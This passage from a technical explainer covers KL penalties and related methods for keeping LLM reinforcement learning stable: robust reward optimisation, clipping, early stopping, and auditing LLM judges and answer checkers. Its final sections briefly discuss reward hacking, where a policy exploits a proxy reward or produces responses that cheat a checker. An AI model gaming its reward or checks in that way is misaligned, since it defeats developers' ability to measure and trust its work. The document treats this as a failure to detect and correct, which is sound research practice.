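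A related proposal, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), keeps a KL term but estimates it only from responses that pass the correctness check, so the reference model's mistakes no longer limit the policy's improvement.

### Repairing the reward

If the reward is flawed, the most direct remedy is to change it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", since the penalty leaves the flaw in place.

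A common fix is to train several reward models and average their scores. An uncertainty penalty also subtracts a measure of how much the scores differ, so a response gets a high final score only if the models consistently rate it highly.

The Wasserstein method instead assumes that the errors in the scores for a prompt add up to at most δ. An adversary chooses the errors that maximise a policy's regret, meaning its shortfall from the best policy under the corrected scores. The method looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose three responses have scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and δ is 1. That policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Standard robust optimisation, which maximises the worst-case reward, would give them 0.5, 0.5 and 0, treating the top two equally even though one scored higher. In training, the Wasserstein method adds a bonus to the proxy reward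 for responses that score well but that the policy rarely gives.

The researchers tested these methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with a proxy that agreed with the gold reward model on 85.7% of comparisons. The gold rewards below are improvements over the initial policy, averaged over five seeds:

| Method | Peak gold reward | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust regret | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
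| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Ensemble average minus disagreement | 1.00 | 36 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 33 |
| Robust worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33 |

Both ensembles did worse than plain PPO, so caution about the reward can do more harm than good. These runs had no KL term in the training loss, so the comparison does not show whether the regret method would beat a well-chosen penalty. The best version increases δ as the policy's KL from the initial model grows, so it still requires loading the reference model.

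Another option is to bound the reward above and below. With a reward of 0 or 1, the target distribution can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most e^(1/β). *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) also derives this limit for image models. The limit disappears as β approaches zero, so a bounded reward limits the increase only when combined with a penalty.

Gradient regularisation and χ² penalties leave the reward as it is and change which policies training favours.

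### Limiting each update or stopping sooner

Some training failures, such as a policy changing too much on one batch, have little to do with the reward. Clipping is the usual safeguard against such changes, but DAPO's developers found that the standard clipping interval was too tight for rare tokens. With ε = 0.2, a token with 1% probability can rise only to 1.2% before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token at 90% faces no effective limit. Raising the upper ε to 0.28 kept the policy's entropy higher, and AIME accuracy rose from 36% to 38%. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) calls it an open question whether clipping alone can stop a policy from losing good responses that the reference gives.

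A KL term can also limit how far each update moves the policy, as in the variant of PPO that uses a KL penalty instead of clipping. Schulman and colleagues doubled the penalty's β when the divergence from the previous policy exceeded 1.5 times a target, and halved it when the divergence fell below the target divided by 1.5. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch with no separate reference model. In that setting, GRPO collapsed without such a term when reward came only at the end of a sequence, and adding one with a β of 0.04 stabilised it.

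For agents, drift from the policy that generated the samples has become the more pressing problem. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a system that separates generation from training for efficiency, and such systems can train on samples from an out-of-date policy. Lambert reports that in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, instability was absent in runs of fewer than 5 turns and grew in runs of more than 10. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe uses no penalty (β = 0).

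Lambert describes newer methods that estimate the change in a token's probability directly and ignore tokens that have changed too much. A token that goes from 0.01% to 0.03% has a ratio of 3, far outside PPO's interval, although its probability has risen by only 0.02 percentage points. One that falls from 90% to 75% has a ratio of 0.83, which is within the interval despite a change of 15 points.

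Stopping training early needs no extra term, only a held-out test set. *What Broke & Why* says the warning sign is that reward and KL rise while the held-out score falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends a β of at least 0.001 or an earlier stop. In the ARMOR experiments, β values up to 0.1 only delayed the decline, which favours stopping early. But the right step varies. With DAPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B peaked at step 140 and Qwen3-8B-Base at step 70.

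### A learned reward model for chat

For chat, the penalty is worth keeping at first, with the K1 estimate in the reward and a β between 0.01 and 0.1, chosen after checking the scale of the reward. It also helps to save checkpoints and to train a second policy with β = 0 as a control. People can then compare responses from both policies with those of the SFT model.

Suppose the control wins 58% of comparisons at 5 nats, 64% at 10 and 61% at 20, while its proxy reward keeps rising. The penalised policy levels off at 10 nats. If it also wins 64%, the penalty has only limited how far the policy moves, and a saved checkpoint of the control would do as well. If it wins 68%, the penalty is worth keeping. Distinguishing 64% from 68% takes about 1,100 comparisons per policy, enough to make the difference twice its standard error. A fresh set of comparisons should confirm the result, because picking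 the best of several checkpoints tends to overstate its win rate.

If the win rate falls while the proxy reward rises at every β, the fix is to change the reward. A sensible first step is to collect new labels on the policy's current responses, since those are the ones the reward model scores incorrectly. If the win rate does not fall but 16 responses to the same prompt are nearly identical, a larger β may not help, and the remedy is one of the methods that target diversity directly.

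### A language model as the judge

The evidence on LLM judges is mixed. A penalty prevented a collapse when a 1.5-billion-parameter model judged mathematics answers, but made no visible difference when a 14-billion-parameter model judged open-ended responses. A reasonable approach is to start with a small penalty and spend most of the effort on checking the judge.

Every hundred steps or so, it helps to have people or a much stronger model examine 200 responses that the judge passed. If 10 are wrong at the start and 40 are wrong later, the error rate has risen from 5% to 20%, far more than chance would explain. In that case, it is better to return to the last checkpoint before the rise and correct the judge before training further than to raise β.

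Comparing the true accuracy of the policy and the reference model across all responses, including those the judge rejected, shows whether the penalty pulls the policy's accuracy up or down. If the policy is more accurate, the penalty pulls its accuracy down, and a smaller β is worth trying. If the policy is less accurate, the penalty pulls its accuracy up, but the reference model would be the better one to use. If short runs at β = 0 and β = 0.1 give the same audit results, the penalty could be dropped and the reference model's memory used for a second judge.

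### A program that checks answers

With a reliable checker, β = 0 is a good starting point, and training can rely on clipping, or on small single updates from large batches, instead of the penalty. KL is still worth measuring, but this can be done after training by scoring a few hundred responses with a saved checkpoint and then with the reference model, so the two never have to be in memory together.

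Accuracy on held-out problems is the main measurement. If it falls while the training reward rises, the best option is to return to the checkpoint where it peaked. Stopping there takes the least compute, and anchoring the penalty to that checkpoint is the better-tested way to continue training. If the reward suddenly collapses, the first things to check are whether the samples come from an out-of-date policy and whether the generation and training software compute different token probabilities. After those checks, a β between 0.0001 and 0.001 is reasonable to try.

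Single-attempt accuracy can also hide a loss, so it helps to measure Pass@k as well. If Pass@k falls, training is probably concentrating on problems the model already solves. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) proves that optimising success within k attempts has the same target as ordinary training with a separate β for each problem. For k = 8 and a base β of 0.1, a problem the reference model solves half the time gets an effective β of about 4.0, while one it solves 1% of the time gets about 0.25. The easy problem's success rate then stays close to its old value, and the hard problem's rises to about 35%.

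If training weakens unrelated skills, it is better to add training data that covers those skills, since a penalty on the new prompts may not protect them. Finally, it is worth reading a sample of the responses that pass the checker. If some of them cheat, the checker should be fixed before β is changed. If the checker can't be fixed, a penalty is worth trying only when the reference model cheats less often than the trained policy.
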